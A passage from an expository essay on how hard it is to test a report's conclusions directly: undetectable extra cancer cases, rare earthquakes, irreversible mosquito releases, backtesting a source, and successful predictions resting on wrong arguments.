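The utility can test the concentration but not the number of cancer cases. The report predicts 28.6 cases over a lifetime of about 70 years, or one every two and a half years. Suppose 1,000 of the town's 200,000 people develop cancer every year for other reasons. Chance alone would change that number by about 30 from year to year, so nobody would notice the extra cases. Even a complete 70-year record would not reveal them, because the total would typically differ from the expected 70,000 by about 265 through chance.

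Something that changes sooner, such as the amount of solvent in people's blood, can stand in for cancer only if somebody shows that it predicts cancer, which adds another link to the argument.

Conclusions about rare events are similarly hard to test. Suppose engineers conclude that a nuclear site will experience a certain level of shaking once in 10,000 years. Even if such shaking were ten times as frequent as they think, there would be a 95 percent chance of seeing none in fifty years. Somebody would have to watch the site for about 30,000 years without seeing any to confirm, from that alone, that it occurs no more than once in 10,000 years. The engineers can compare their ground-motion model with records of smaller earthquakes, but they have to assume that the model also holds for larger ones.

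Other conclusions can be tested only by acting on them. If a report argues that it is safe to release a modified mosquito that will spread by itself, the full test is to release it, and nobody can take it back if the report is wrong. A trial in a large cage is safer but can't show what happens when the insects meet species that weren't in the cage. In such cases the decision depends more on the written argument, so the points where the argument passes from one discipline to another need more careful checking.

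A reader who can't test a conclusion might test its source instead. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, suggests testing discovery software on established findings, using only papers published before a cutoff date. The utility could similarly give an AI system the information available before another town built its treatment plant, and compare its forecast with what happened. This is harder with a language model than with the software Bekhuis had in mind, because the model's training data may include the outcome. A good track record also doesn't show that any single report is correct.

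### Right predictions from wrong arguments

A prediction can also come true when the argument behind it is wrong. If fish oil helps because it relaxes the arteries, patients will do better in a trial even if its effect on viscosity makes no difference. Anyone who took the trial as proof of the viscosity argument might recommend another treatment that lowers viscosity, and it might not work.

A successful prediction should count for more when the rival explanation makes the result less likely. Suppose a reader thinks an argument and its rival are equally likely to be right, and the argument gives a certain result a 95 percent chance. If the rival gives that result a 90 percent chance, seeing it should raise her confidence in the argument only from 50 to 51 percent. If the rival gives it a 10 percent chance, her confidence should rise to 90 percent.

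Errors can also cancel. If the solvent report had overstated the concentration by a factor of 2.5 and understated the cancer risk by the same factor, its predicted number of cases would have been right. The utility could have used that number safely, but a neighbouring town that reused the risk figure with measurements of its own water would have expected far too few cases.

It therefore helps to pick a test that would come out differently if the argument's most likely rival were true. For fish oil, researchers could measure the viscosity of the patients' blood along with the time to an attack. If the attacks came later but the blood was as viscous as before, the treatment would have worked, but Swanson would have been wrong that it works by lowering viscosity.
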